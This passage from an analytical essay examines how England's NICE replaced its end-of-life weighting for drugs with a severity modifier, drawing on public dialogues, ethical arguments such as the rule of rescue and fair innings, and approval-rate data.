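The votes support the secondary parts of the advice much better than its central purpose of paying more for longer life near death. A defender of the advice could reply that terminal cancer is extremely severe, and that 21 members accepted extreme severity as a reason to pay more. At the earlier meeting, the Council had also counted life expectancy as part of severity, and had recognised that some people want to live long enough to see an important event, whatever their quality of life. But the 27 members cast 245 votes, or about nine each. When people approve of that many reasons, we can learn little from their votes about which reasons matter most, and nothing about how much extra to pay.

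NICE cited the Council among its grounds for the advice, but the timing suggests that the votes had little influence. The Council met from 27 to 29 November. The advice took effect in early January after a five-week consultation, so NICE must have published its draft by about 1 December, either before the Council voted or within days of the vote. *Is it time for NICE to revise its threshold?* (2009), an article by the communications company Rx Comms, reports that the Council's findings were due to go to NICE's board in May, four months after the advice took effect. The board also had no duty to follow them. *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health* explains that NICE's values are ultimately those its board endorses, and that the Council was one influence among several, including government policy and research.

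### What counts as severe

NICE now recruits a new group for each topic, in a programme called NICE Listens. For the 2025 dialogue, a research company called The Social Agency recruited 30 people from around London, Birmingham and Stockport, with a mix of ages, incomes and ethnic backgrounds. Of these, 23 completed all four workshops, which ran between July and September.

In the first workshop, participants ranked six conditions, including dermatitis, dementia and advanced breast cancer, and couldn't agree on what made one more severe than another. Pain, suffering and the risk of death came up most often. Some ranked dementia high because of the burden on families, while others ranked it low because they thought patients were often unaware of their decline.

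*It's hard to say anything definitive about what severity really is* (Stenmarck, Whitehurst and colleagues, 2024) reports similar disagreement in group interviews with 59 people in Norway. Sometimes people treated severity as personal experience, so a broken leg could be a catastrophe for one patient and a nuisance for another. At other times they wanted common criteria, such as the patient's prognosis, and one man admitted that he probably felt his own ailments were worse than they were. They also talked about the patient's circumstances, including money, dependent children and the cost to society. The same person could hold more than one of these ideas.

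Absolute and proportional shortfall fit the wish for common criteria but leave out most of what the Norwegians said about personal experience and circumstances. The English participants nevertheless liked QALY shortfall once the moderators had explained it, because it covered both daily life and life expectancy, and many used it in later discussions. A single dialogue can't show whether they adopted it because it matched what they already believed or because it was the only measure anyone had taught them.

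### Four treatments and a low score for two more months

In the third workshop, 24 participants acted as a NICE committee. They read about four hypothetical treatments and scored each on how much of a priority its approval should be. The table shows their average scores and the weight NICE's current rule would give each treatment.

| Condition | Some of what participants learned | NICE's weight | Average score |
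|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal muscular atrophy | Affects very young children, who lose 24 QALYs, or 96% of their remaining healthy life | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| Sickle cell disease | Patients lose 12 QALYs, and the treatment is close to a cure | 1.2 | 7.6 |
| Severe asthma | Asthma affects millions of people | 1 | 7.0 |
| Pancreatic cancer | Mostly affects people over 70, and the treatment adds two months of life | 1.2 | 4.9 |

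Participants agreed that pancreatic cancer was severe, but they gave the drug a low score because it added so little time and was not a cure, and because most of the patients had already had the chance of a long life. Spinal muscular atrophy got the highest score, and the reason participants mentioned most often was that it affects young children. Very few gave it priority because of its severity alone.

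Someone who fully agreed with NICE's weights would still want a cure for sickle cell disease much more than two extra months of life with pancreatic cancer. Two months is at most 0.17 QALY, which the weight of 1.2 raises to 0.2, whereas the cure could restore up to 12 QALYs before any weighting. The participants' scores therefore don't show that they thought 1.2 was too high for pancreatic cancer. They also gave the scores before they knew what the treatments cost, so the scores show how much they wanted each treatment but not whether they thought it was worth the money.

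The exercise doesn't directly test the old end-of-life premium, since that rule normally required at least three extra months of life. It also changed several things at once, and the same drug might have scored very differently if it had given two years to patients in their thirties.

The moderators then revealed the costs. Only the asthma treatment fell within NICE's normal range. The severity weight could apply to the other three, but it would change the decision only for the one the moderators called Treatment C. If the letters follow the order of conditions in their script, this was the pancreatic cancer drug. In that case, NICE's rule would have helped the treatment participants wanted least, while the two they wanted most would have remained too expensive unless the manufacturers cut their prices.

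### How opportunity cost changed people's views

Many participants accepted extra weight for severe conditions from the start because they thought people in greater need should get more help. After learning about opportunity cost, many of them became less comfortable with the extra weight. Some wanted the money to go wherever it would do the most good, even if some treatments for severe conditions lost priority. Others thought it unfair for people to lose care because their own condition was less severe. Many ended up wanting NICE to use the weight infrequently, for highly effective treatments whose benefits could justify the loss elsewhere.

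People were also surprised that NICE doesn't know which services lose funding when it approves a drug. Some argued that NICE can't make an ethical decision without this information. That objection applies whenever NICE approves a drug that costs more per unit of health gained than the care it displaces, whether or not NICE applies a severity weight.

The same lesson shaped their views on patients near death. Most preferred the current severity weight to the old end-of-life premium, partly because it covers more conditions. Some also thought that people who weren't near death had more to gain from treatment and more to contribute to society. Others assumed that dying patients would often prefer palliative care to a little more time. They did not oppose spending money on the dying, and their reasoning would allow extra weight for a treatment that relieves severe pain near the end of life.

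Some participants suggested raising NICE's standard threshold, even though this would increase the opportunity costs that worried them. They had learned that NICE applied the severity weight in 35% of its decisions over two and a half years, and they took this as a sign that the threshold was too low. The dialogue spent little time on how NICE sets the threshold, and the speaker from the ABPI had pointed out that it hadn't changed in 25 years while the cost of developing drugs had risen.

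### Where no consensus emerged

People disagreed about age even when they agreed on the principle. Many thought that the young deserved a fair chance of a long life and should get extra weight, but became uncomfortable when they considered that older patients would lose out. Some pointed out that older people had paid taxes all their lives. A minority thought that any use of age was discrimination.

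Everyone thought the number of patients mattered, but they disagreed about which way it should count. Some wanted extra weight for common conditions, even less severe ones, because more people would benefit. Others feared this would take money and research away from rare diseases. Giving common conditions extra weight partly counts the same thing twice, because cost per QALY doesn't get worse when more people need a treatment. A drug for a million people brings more total benefit than a drug for a hundred, but it also takes more money from other patients.

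Participants also disagreed about the cut-offs and the weights. They found the figures of 1.2 and 1.7 arbitrary, and some preferred a sliding scale. Those who wanted higher weights hoped to help more people in great need, while opponents expected drug companies to respond by raising their prices. Others thought the debate missed the point, because they cared about how well the treatments worked, not how many NICE approved.

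The most popular reform was to give extra weight to treatments that stop a condition from becoming severe. People thought this was obvious and expected it to save the NHS money later. Whether it saves money depends on the treatment, since early treatment can mean paying for many patients who would never have become severely ill.

### How the group and the materials may have affected the results

Twenty-three people can't show how common a view is in England. The recruiters deliberately included many people from ethnic minorities and low-income households, but all three participants in the "White Other" category had left by the end. People at the end of life could not reasonably take part in a long and possibly distressing process, so participants who said dying patients would prefer palliative care were guessing. Some participants said NICE should ask patients.

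Participants and moderators also used "end of life" loosely, for anyone near the end of their lifespan, whether from old age, severe illness or both. They never discussed the 24-month limit in NICE's old rule. A 35-year-old with 18 months to live would have met that limit, but most participants hardly had such a patient in mind when they opposed paying for a few more weeks. The finding is therefore good evidence that they doubted the value of small extensions of life for older people, but much weaker evidence of their views on nearness to death itself. Surveys, which can hold age constant, also lean against favouring patients because they are near death.

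The organisers tried to balance the information. Of the four experts in the second workshop, one argued for giving more to those in greatest need and another for valuing every QALY equally. A NICE employee explained who loses when NICE pays more, and the ABPI's speaker argued that many treatments would be unavailable without the severity weight. Seventeen of the 20 people who filled in the final questionnaire agreed that the workshops were fair and balanced.

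Some of the wording could still have influenced participants. The moderators' script described approving treatments above the normal range as "bending the rules", which makes the weight sound like an abuse. In the other direction, moderators told people in the first workshop that the evidence, though inconclusive, showed that society wanted to spend more on severe conditions. According to the notes for the NICE employee's talk, most treatments qualifying for the weight were for late-stage cancer, but in NICE's final report, terminal or incurable cancers make up a third of the cases. One participant complained that the system must be going wrong if it mostly approved drugs for end-stage cancer. Participants might have been less dissatisfied if they had heard only the lower figure.

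Most participants opposed giving extra weight to conditions that affect disadvantaged groups, often because they feared a public backlash. A few younger participants from ethnic minorities strongly supported the idea. Anti-immigration protests were taking place at the time of the workshops, and NICE acknowledges in its annex that participants might have answered differently in a calmer period.

Only half of those who completed the questionnaire believed their input would affect NICE's decisions. The others' doubts were reasonable, given how NICE used the Council's votes in 2008.

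### Informed views or first reactions?

The best reason to prefer informed views is that a first reaction may rest on a mistake. People who don't know that other patients will lose care haven't really considered whether the dying should come before those patients. If learning this would change their answer, NICE has little reason to follow the original one.

Critics can reply that people who have spent ten hours with experts no longer represent the public. Most taxpayers will never attend a workshop on QALYs, and they may see a rule based on the participants' conclusions as something NICE taught the participants to want. The people who stay to the end are also unusual. Three of the 30 recruits left after the first workshop because the topic didn't interest them, and many other people probably would have too.

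This objection applies more strongly to some changes of mind than others. Learning that the budget is fixed corrects a factual error, and the correction would be the same whoever taught it. Deciding that need matters more than total health is a change of values, and a different speaker might have persuaded the group otherwise. An organiser could check for this by running several groups with different speakers and comparing their conclusions.

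The 2008 and 2025 meetings are a rough version of that check. Both groups supported taking severity into account, and neither was very enthusiastic about paying extra just to extend life. But the 2008 Council unanimously rejected a formula for severity, while many of the 2025 participants were comfortable with QALY shortfall and some wanted a more finely graded scale of weights. The teaching therefore seems more likely to affect people's views on how to measure severity than their support for considering it.

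Researchers could also separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the discussion. In a large survey like the one whose main phase NICE began in January 2026, they could explain opportunity cost to a random half of the respondents and compare their answers with those of the other half. If the explanation alone produced the doubts that appeared in the workshops, it would be much harder to attribute those doubts to the experts or to group pressure.

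## Is there a moral case for extra weight near death, whatever the surveys say?

Extra weight for dying patients might be right even if most people rejected it, because surveys and workshops record what people believe, and a majority can be wrong. Some patients near death have a good moral case for extra help, but none of the arguments for it supports the rule NICE wrote in 2009, and several would justify extra help for quite different patients.

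Suppose Ann has one year to live and Ben has ten. A treatment would add six months in full health to the end of either patient's life. It costs the same for both, and the health service can afford to treat only one.

### Equal value for equal gains

The simplest answer is that Ann and Ben have equal claims, because each would gain half a QALY. A weight of 1.7 for Ann would put her six months ahead of even ten months for Ben, and anyone who supports that weight should be able to tell Ben why.

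NICE's ordinary method already gives Ann's extra months more weight than his. It discounts future health by 3.5% a year, and her months come nine years sooner, so they count about 1.36 times as much. The moral question is whether she deserves more weight than that.

Culyer (2017), in *Ethics, priorities and cancer*, bases the case for equal weights on opportunity cost. He accepts that health services have aims besides health, but he thinks sacrificing some patients' health for those aims requires a powerful moral argument, and he puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the exception.

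The patients who lose are easy to forget because nobody knows who they are. The health economist Richard Cookson (2015) notes that NICE counts losses to these unknown patients in the same way as benefits to the known patients who would use a new treatment. That seems right, since Ben's ten months are worth as much to him whether or not the committee has heard of him.

### The rule of rescue

Many people find this way of thinking cold. Jonsen (1986), in *Bentham in a box*, compared the assessment of health technologies to Jeremy Bentham's scheme for calculating pleasure and pain. He coined the term "rule of rescue" for the urge to save an identifiable person from avoidable death. Culyer quotes him as writing that "our moral response to the imminence of death demands that we rescue the doomed".

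People feel a strong urge to rescue those near death. In *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation*, Sinclair (2021) imagines a Chilean minister refusing to save the miners trapped underground in 2010 because the cost per life year was 20% above the normal limit for health care. The public would have been outraged. Sinclair also cites Oregon's first health care plan of the early 1990s, which ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness. It placed surgery for appendicitis just below splints for a jaw disorder, and David Hadorn's analysis blamed the plan's failure on results like this.

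McKie and Richardson (2003) offer a utilitarian defence in *The rule of rescue*, arguing that rescues make people better off by strengthening their belief that they live in a community that values life highly. Richardson and McKie (2017) add that the usual methods of scoring health miss this benefit because they measure only what health is worth to the individual.

But McKie and Richardson also see a fairness problem, since being identifiable doesn't seem to be a good reason for getting more help. In Sinclair's example, a panel pays for one patient's drug after meeting him, and a week later new general criteria rule out the drug for a clinically identical patient whom the panel has not met. It would be hard to defend that difference to the second patient.

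NICE writes guidance for whole groups of patients, not for identified individuals like Ann or Ben. If Ben's story reached the newspapers first, identifiability would favour him. Ann is closer to death, but the treatment would only move her death from 12 months away to 18, so it wouldn't be a rescue like that of the Chilean miners, many of whom could expect decades more life.

The reassurance argument also depends on what people know about opportunity cost. A community that learned about it, as the participants in NICE's 2025 dialogue did, might find expensive rescues less reassuring.

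### Time to prepare, and hope

Sinclair thinks people mistakenly attribute the urge to rescue the miners to identifiability. The wish to save young lives can't fully explain the urge either, because rescuers would have tried just as hard if the miners had been 80. He suggests instead that people hate to see anyone die without time to prepare. Dying people want to put their affairs in order, say goodbye, settle old disputes and come to terms with death, which he describes as closing one's life story in the right way.

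To isolate the idea, Sinclair compares two groups of 40-year-olds who all have a month to live. One group has known since age 20, and the other has just found out. He would give nine extra weeks to the newly diagnosed patients rather than ten to the others. QALYs can't justify that choice, and neither can age at death, which is almost the same for both groups.

This is probably the best argument for extra weight near death, but it gives little support for extra weight in Ann's case. Sinclair guesses that extra preparation time becomes less valuable after a few months and that a year is enough even for someone with a complicated life. Ann already has a year, so her six months would come too late to justify much extra weight. The patient with the strongest claim is someone who has just learned they have a week to live and could have one more. NICE's rule normally excluded that patient, because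 it required a gain of at least three months.

Sinclair would therefore change the premium by measuring life expectancy from the diagnosis, giving the most weight to the first months and less after that, and dropping the minimum gain. The same reasoning would give priority to preventing heart attacks, which kill suddenly, over preventing slow cancers. He admits that this is somewhat counterintuitive.

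He also concedes that perhaps nobody would give up years of life for the chance to prepare for death, just as most people wouldn't give them up for a better funeral. He thinks fellow citizens still owe dying people this chance out of respect and compassion. But a funeral doesn't normally shorten a stranger's life. If Ann wouldn't give up some of her own time for the chance to prepare, it's hard to see why Ben should give up some of his so that she can have it.

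Hope is another benefit that QALYs might miss. Culyer considers a patient in despair whose last chance is an expensive drug. If the drug doesn't work, the hope is false and the patient needs honest advice. If it works a little, a committee has to judge whether it would relieve the despair, and whether that relief is worth the health that other people would lose. Culyer allows that there may be a case for extra weight here but calls the ground "flimsy". QALYs already capture part of the benefit, because the EQ-5D includes a question about anxiety and depression.

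*Terminal Care and The Value of Life Near Its End* argues more broadly that existing research on the value of life often undervalues life near its end. As far as that claim rests on what dying patients would pay, the dead-anyway effect makes it a poor guide to spending other people's taxes. Ben's treatment may also have benefits that QALYs miss, such as sparing his family work and worry. Such benefits justify a premium only if they are larger for dying patients than for others, and Culyer wants evidence that they are.

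### Is a month worth more when few are left?

Another argument, borrowed from the economics of money, is that an extra month may matter more to someone with few months left, just as an extra pound matters more to someone with few pounds. The treatment would make Ann's remaining life 50% longer and Ben's only 5% longer.

How much this matters depends on how quickly the value of extra time falls. Suppose that value rises with the logarithm of the time a person has. If a patient has L years without treatment, six more months are worth

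ln((L + 0.5) / L)

With L counted from today, this gives 0.405 for Ann and 0.049 for Ben, so her months would deserve about 8.3 times the weight of his.

That result depends heavily on counting from today. Ben's extra months also come at the end of his life. In nine years he will have one year left, as Ann does now, and he may want six more months just as badly. The comparison with money fails because a rich person may never become poor, whereas everyone eventually has little time left. A defender could reply that people do the most important things first, so a later year adds less to a life. But then the years Ann has already lived should count as well.

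### The worse off, and people who die young

Many philosophers hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Culyer objects that giving priority to severe illness ignores how well a treatment works and what other patients lose because of it. This is a good objection to a rule that always puts the sickest first, but a much weaker one to a value weight. The weight multiplies the benefit, so a useless treatment still scores zero.

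Deciding who is worse off is the harder problem. Ann has less time ahead of her than Ben, but she may already have had a much longer life. *Intergenerational Equity* (Williams, 1997) examines the fair innings argument, using 70 years as an example of a normal span of health. On this view, people who get less have been "cheated", and people who get more are "living on borrowed time". Kappel and Sandøe, quoted by Sinclair, compare extending old people's lives instead of young people's to giving money to the rich instead of the poor.

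The next table applies the logarithm to whole lives as well as to the time remaining. It assumes full health throughout and shows how heavily Ann's six months would count relative to Ben's.

| Ann's age | Ben's age | Weight for Ann, counting time from today | Weight for Ann, counting time from birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 70 | 8.3 | 2.6 |
| 90 | 30 | 8.3 | 0.44 |

The exact figures mean little, because another formula would give different ones. But where we start counting can reverse who gets priority. In the last row, Ben will die at 40 and Ann at 91. Counting from today strongly favours Ann, while counting from birth favours Ben by more than two to one.

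Suppose a 30-year-old and a 90-year-old both have one year to live and would both gain six months. NICE's old premium treated them the same, and so would an argument based on how little time each has left. A fair innings rule would favour the 30-year-old, as would most people in Abel Olsen's survey. Sinclair's argument about preparation probably would too, because he thinks old age itself gives people some warning of death. Being near death and dying young are different misfortunes, and a rule based only on remaining time doesn't account for the second.

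However, fair innings doesn't easily justify rescuing the 80-year-old miners. They have all had their 70 years, yet hardly anyone would leave them underground. Sinclair would keep both principles and give extra weight to people who would die young and to people who would die without warning. Someone who accepts both still has to decide how much each should count.

### Eleven arguments for NICE's premium

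In *Can the NICE "End-of-Life Premium" Be Given a Coherent Ethical Justification?* (2013), Cookson considered eleven arguments for NICE's rule and rejected all of them. He thought seven were irrelevant to a national agency that systematically assesses value for money, and that the other four were relevant but would lead to a very different rule if applied consistently.

| Argument | The basic idea | Why Cookson rejects it |
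|---|---|---|
| Rule of rescue | Save identifiable people from imminent death | Wrong setting |
| Fair chances | Everyone should have some chance of treatment | Wrong setting |
| Willingness to pay once ill | Dying patients would pay a great deal for more time | Wrong setting |
| Caring externality | Other people benefit from knowing that patients get help | Wrong setting |
| Financial protection | Public funding spares patients ruinous bills | Wrong setting |
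| Symbolic value | Paying for treatment expresses respect for life | Wrong setting |
| Diminishing value of future years | The next year is worth more than a distant one | Wrong setting |
| Concentration of benefits | Large gains for a few beat tiny gains for many | Supports a different rule |
| Dread | People especially fear some illnesses | Supports a different rule |
| Time to settle one's affairs | Dying people need time to prepare | Supports a different rule |
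| Severity | The sickest patients have the strongest claim | Supports a different rule |

Cookson argues that nearness to death is too narrow a definition of severity. Severity is also a matter of degree, whereas patients either met NICE's criteria or didn't. The other three arguments would support giving extra weight to something other than nearness to death. The argument for concentrating benefits, for example, would favour a drug that gives Ben ten more years over one that gives Ann three more months. The argument from dread would justify extra weight for any frightening disease, including one that kills slowly, and Culyer points out that people fear many diseases besides cancer.

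Sinclair's work is partly a reply, since it gives the rule of rescue a form that a national agency could use. NICE can't know which patients will become identifiable, but it can find out how long people with a disease usually live after diagnosis. However, his redesigned premium differs so much from NICE's actual rule that it supports Cookson's verdict on that rule.

Cookson accepts that some of the seven arguments may be relevant outside NICE's routine work, for example when politicians or doctors respond to an exceptional emergency. In practice the line between the two isn't so clear. NICE says it cannot apply the rule of rescue, but *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* argues that NICE's approach to treatments for very rare diseases is consistent with the rule, even if NICE has other reasons for it.

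A defender of the premium could also say that several weak arguments add up. Ann may be severely ill, frightened and unprepared, and each of these might justify a little extra weight. But then a patient with all three problems should get more weight than a patient with one, and Ben should get some if he has any of them. NICE's criteria didn't include fear or preparation.

Or the defender could say that any practical rule needs cut-offs, and that two years and three months are good enough. That would be more convincing if NICE had explained what the cut-offs were meant to approximate, but Charlton found no explanation. The cut-offs also combined badly with other rules. *An empirical ethics study of the coherence of NICE technology appraisal policy* points out that patients with terminal cancer could benefit from both the premium and the Cancer Drugs Fund's tolerance of uncertain evidence,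 while patients with other conditions and a slightly better prognosis might get neither.

### Which arguments also cover quality of life

NICE gave the premium only to treatments that lengthen life, and few of the arguments justify that limit. The rule of rescue comes close to justifying it because the rule is mainly about saving lives, although *The rule of rescue* also discusses extending the rule to conditions that don't threaten life.

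The need to prepare for death is a better explanation. Sinclair compares a late warning of death with a late warning of rheumatoid arthritis. People with arthritis can still do many of the things that matter to them, so an early warning makes much less difference than it does for death.

The other main arguments apply to quality of life as well. If Ann's remaining months are especially valuable because she has so few, making one of them free of pain is especially valuable too. If she deserves priority because she is worse off, that is as much a reason to relieve her pain as to give her more time. Fair innings, as Williams describes it, concerns a normal span of health, so years of illness can also leave someone short of it. Culyer adds that palliative care may sometimes relieve fear better than a drug with a modest effect on symptoms.

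Even Sinclair's argument doesn't support extra weight for every added month. He would give similar priority to patients about to fall into a permanent coma or lose their mental capacities, because they too are about to lose the chance to say goodbye. On that reasoning, a drug that keeps a dying patient lucid for the last few weeks deserves extra weight, but one that adds three months of unconsciousness doesn't. NICE's rule could give extra weight to the second drug but not the first.

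## Why did England drop its end-of-life weight, and does the replacement match public opinion?

NICE replaced its end-of-life weight in January 2022 because it had found little evidence that the public values extra time near death above other health gains. It now gives extra weight to severe conditions, which most people want to favour. But NICE derived the size of the new weights from its own past decisions, and a later survey suggests that people would spread extra weight over many more conditions.

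### The case against the old rule

NICE reviewed its methods between 2019 and 2022 and consulted on them twice. Its second consultation paper, *Review of methods for health technology evaluation programmes* (2021), claims in its summary that there was "no evidence" that society values treatments at the end of life over other treatments. It later calls the evidence "limited", which is closer to the truth, since eight of the 23 studies that Shah and colleagues reviewed supported extra weight. NICE didn't need the stronger claim, because mixed evidence is already a poor basis for departing from equal weights.

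The old rule also helped mainly cancer drugs and rarely applied to children. Wailoo and colleagues found that the average age of patients was 59 in the decisions that met its criteria. In those decisions, only one treatment, for babies and young children with spinal muscular atrophy, was for patients with an average age below 37.

NICE found more evidence of public concern for severe illness, which covers poor quality of life as well as early death. But it admitted that it didn't know how much extra weight people would support once they considered what other patients would lose. It designed a temporary replacement for the end-of-life premium rather than wait for research to answer that question. Its reasons were that the premium had weak support and that most people who responded to the first consultation wanted severity to replace it.

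### How the severity modifier works

The weight depends on absolute or proportional shortfall, whichever gives the higher result.

| Weight | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 12 QALYs | Below 0.85 |
| 1.2 | 12 to just under 18 | 0.85 to just under 0.95 |
| 1.7 | 18 or more | 0.95 or more |

The next table uses invented figures for two patients. The first has a chronic lung disease and many years left, so the old rule gave no extra weight to treating it. The second has advanced cancer and about 18 months left, at a quality of life of roughly 0.75. An available drug would add four months.

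| | 30-year-old with lung disease | 65-year-old with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected QALYs without the condition | 21 | 11 |
| Expected QALYs with current treatment | 8 | 1.1 |
| Absolute shortfall | 13 | 9.9 |
| Proportional shortfall | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Weight under the old rule | 1 | Up to 1.7 |
| Weight now | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Cost per QALY of the new drug | £35,000 | £45,000 |
| Upper limit under the old rule | £30,000 | £50,000 |
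| Upper limit from 2022 | £36,000 | £36,000 |

The change puts the lung drug within its cost limit and the cancer drug over its limit. Before the threshold rose in April 2026, the cancer drug's manufacturer would have had to cut the extra cost by a fifth to meet the limit. The limit for that drug is now £42,000, so a cut of about 7% would be enough.

Some dying patients who qualified for extra weight under the end-of-life rule get none under the severity rule. NICE gave the example of advanced melanoma, a skin cancer that can leave people feeling fairly well for most of their last two years. A 72-year-old who could expect 9 QALYs without the disease and 1.5 with it would have a proportional shortfall of 0.83, just too low for a weight of 1.2. This makes sense under a rule about severity, because someone who feels well has lost less than someone in pain for the same length of time.

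The new rule still treats similar patients very differently near its cut-offs. The 65-year-old in the table would get a weight of 1.7 with 0.5 QALY left, but 1.2 with 0.6 QALY left. That difference, about five weeks in full health, lowers the upper limit under the 2022 range from £51,000 to £36,000.

### Where 1.2 and 1.7 came from

NICE wanted the change to be "opportunity cost neutral", meaning that the new weights should displace about as much care from other patients as the old premium had. To check this, it calculated what weight each of 364 decisions from 2011 to 2019 would have received.

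| Past decisions | Number | Weight 1.7 | Weight 1.2 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met the end-of-life criteria | 65 | 14 | 44 | 7 |
| Other cancer treatments | 88 | 12 | 33 | 43 |
| Treatments for other diseases | 211 | 4 | 34 | 173 |
| All | 364 | 30 | 111 | 223 |

Under the old rule, 65 decisions each had up to 0.7 of extra weight, or 45.5 in total. Write H for the new weight in the most severe group and M for the weight in the middle group. The total stays the same if

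30 × (H − 1) + 111 × (M − 1) = 45.5

Many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. If H is 1.7, M is about 1.22. A single weight for all 141 severe cases would be about 1.32. H could be as high as 2.5, but then M would have to fall almost to 1. NICE consulted on two pairs, 1.7 with 1.2 and 1.5 with 1.25, and adopted the first. That pair gives an average weight of 1.119 across the 364 decisions, compared with 1.125 under the old rule.

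NICE used no survey data in this calculation. It also based the cut-offs partly on how many past decisions would qualify. NICE had dropped the end-of-life premium for lack of public support, but it then used that premium to set the total amount of extra weight. That total derives from the £50,000 limit, which grew out of the prices drug companies charged.

NICE argues that society might value severe conditions more, less or about as much as the old rule implied, and that leaving the total unchanged is the least disruptive choice until someone finds out. This is sensible as a stopgap. It protects other patients from losing more care than before, but it gives no reason to think that the earlier loss was the right amount.

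The calculation also treats every decision as equally expensive, which Wailoo and colleagues call a pragmatic simplification. Suppose NICE approves two drugs that bring each patient the same gain, one for 100 patients and one for 10,000. If the smaller group gets a weight of 1.7 and the larger group 1.2, the average per decision is 1.45. Swapping the weights leaves that average unchanged, but the average per patient rises from about 1.2 to almost 1.7, and the NHS could give up far more care elsewhere.

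### How many cancer drugs lost weight

NICE expected from the start that some drugs would do worse under the replacement. Of the 65 end-of-life decisions, 58 would have kept some extra weight, but for 44 of those the weight would have dropped to 1.2. NICE had cost figures for 25 of the drugs in that group of 44 that it had recommended for routine use. About 19 of the 25 would have become too expensive unless their manufacturers lowered their prices.

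In *Understanding the NICE severity premium*, Njoroge, Walton and Hodgson (2024) applied the new weights to 132 appraisals that NICE published between 2020 and 2022. Committees had used the end-of-life premium in 46 of them. Under the new rule, five of these 46 would have kept a weight of 1.7, another 32 would have had a weight of 1.2, and nine would have had no extra weight. So 37 of the 46 (80%) would still have had some extra weight. The abstract gives 42 (91%), but the results and the table both support 37.

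That count may be slightly low. In five of the 46 cases, NICE withheld from its public documents how many QALYs patients could expect with current treatment, so the researchers assumed 2, the most that someone with less than two years to live could have. Wailoo and colleagues, who had the confidential figures and a larger sample, found that 74 of 81 end-of-life decisions (91%) would have kept some extra weight. Their average weight would still have fallen to 1.28, well below 1.7.

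Cancer drugs still benefit most. They made up 45 of the 57 cases that qualified for extra weight in the York study, and no treatment for any other disease reached a weight of 1.7. A few treatments for conditions such as multiple sclerosis, treatment-resistant depression and short bowel syndrome reached 1.2. Njoroge and colleagues expected the change to bring lower prices or more refusals, but thought it might also direct NHS money to where it does more good.

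### Did the total stay the same?

NICE's *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024) compares the old and new rules, using decisions up to July 2024. Wailoo's team analysed the same decisions. NICE funded their study and employs four of its six authors.

| Decisions | Rule | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| 464 from 2009 to 2021 | Old rule, as committees applied it | 1.122 |
| The same 464 | New rule, applied in hindsight | 1.116 |
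| 91 from 2022 to July 2024 | New rule, as committees applied it | 1.125 |
| The same 91 | Old rule, as NICE staff estimated it | 1.169 |

Wailoo and colleagues compare average weights of 1.116 and 1.125. Both come from the new rule, so they show that committees have used it about as much as NICE expected. The before-and-after comparison is between 1.122 under the old rule and 1.125 under the new one, which are also very close. On this evidence, NICE kept the average weight at its historical level.

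The last row is less favourable to NICE. More of the recent drugs were for dying patients, 24% compared with 17.5% before, so the old rule would have given them an estimated average weight of 1.169. The new rule gave them about a quarter less extra weight than that. NICE thinks its staff's estimate is probably too high, and the rise in the share of drugs for dying patients may be chance. But drug companies have a point when they complain that the change has made NICE less generous to the drugs they are now bringing forward.

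Ninety-one decisions are too few to show whether the two rules are equally generous. NICE estimated that it would need more than 400 decisions under the new rule to detect a difference of 0.05 in the average weight, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the rules are equally generous. NICE has promised to investigate the causes if the running average falls below 1.10 for two quarters in a row.

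### What patient groups and companies objected to

NICE received 157 responses to its second consultation, 44% of them from industry and 31% from patient organisations. According to NICE's *Methods proposals second consultation response* (2022), respondents broadly supported a severity modifier, and many thought it fairer than the old rule. But they thought the cut-offs were too high and the top weight too low. They expected most drugs to get a weight of only 1.2, which they thought too low to change many decisions, and some feared that patients would lose access to the kinds of drugs the old rule had let through. Some suggested adopting the Dutch cut-off of about 0.7 for the most severe conditions.

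Some respondents worried about older people. A 75-year-old with 8 expected QALYs can qualify only through proportional shortfall, and only if the condition leaves no more than 1.2 QALYs. A fast-growing cancer could reduce them that far, but many disabling long-term illnesses wouldn't.

Companies almost unanimously rejected opportunity cost neutrality, arguing that a separate agreement already limited what the NHS spent on branded medicines, so NICE had no need to protect the budget as well. This is reasonable if the limit is so firm that paying more for one drug adds nothing to the total bill. Otherwise, other patients still lose. The ABPI has continued the campaign, and its *Understanding medicines access* warns that strict neutrality could limit access to late-stage treatments. The dispute has also reached Parliament, where the Health and Social Care Committee took up NICE's appraisal of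 the breast cancer drug trastuzumab deruxtecan (Enhertu).

The ABPI's own tally of how NICE uses the modifier gives less favourable results. NICE replied that the tally relies on what companies choose to submit and covers only 76% of eligible appraisals. The tally also counts each appraisal once, whereas NICE counts every decision within an appraisal, such as separate rulings for two groups of patients. The difference matters because when NICE recalculated its own figures by appraisal, the average weight fell from 1.157 under the old rule to 1.102 under the new one, which is about a third less extra weight. NICE prefers to count decisions because it designed the modifier that way. That makes its comparison consistent, but neutrality is supposed to be about patients or money, and neither method counts those.

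NICE also pointed out that it can't adopt a more generous rule without the agreement of the Department of Health and Social Care, because such a rule would cost more. In a written answer to Parliament on 13 January 2026, the health minister Zubir Ahmed defended neutrality as a way to protect a finite NHS budget (Ahmed (2026), in *Medical Treatments*). The higher threshold the government had announced six weeks earlier puts pressure on the same budget.

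### Approval rates since the change

NICE responds to the charge that it is denying people treatment mainly by saying that it now approves more drugs. It approved the drug in 82.5% of the 464 decisions made before it replaced the end-of-life weight, and in 83.5% of the 91 made afterwards. By September 2025, the approval rate since the change had reached 87.0%, according to Ahmed. In its latest annual report, NICE says it currently approves 91% of the medicines it evaluates, though it may have counted them differently.

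The approval rate for advanced cancer rose from 69% to 81%. NICE also approved 20 of the 22 recent drugs that would probably have met the old end-of-life criteria, even though 14 of the 22 got a weight of only 1.2 and one got no extra weight. Most drugs in the middle group had been forecast to fail at their old prices, so many companies probably charged less. This suggests that they had been overpaid under the old premium.

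Other explanations are possible, though. A company that expects a refusal may never submit its drug, and then no refusal appears in the figures. Appeals and complicated cases also take longer, so they are less likely to be in a sample of finished appraisals.

NICE has relied too heavily on one comparison of approval rates. It told the public that it approved 84.4% of drugs with a severity weight, compared with 82.7% of those with the old end-of-life weight. But the first figure is 27 out of 32. If NICE had refused one more of those drugs, the rate would have been 81%, below the old one.

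### A survey that the industry paid for

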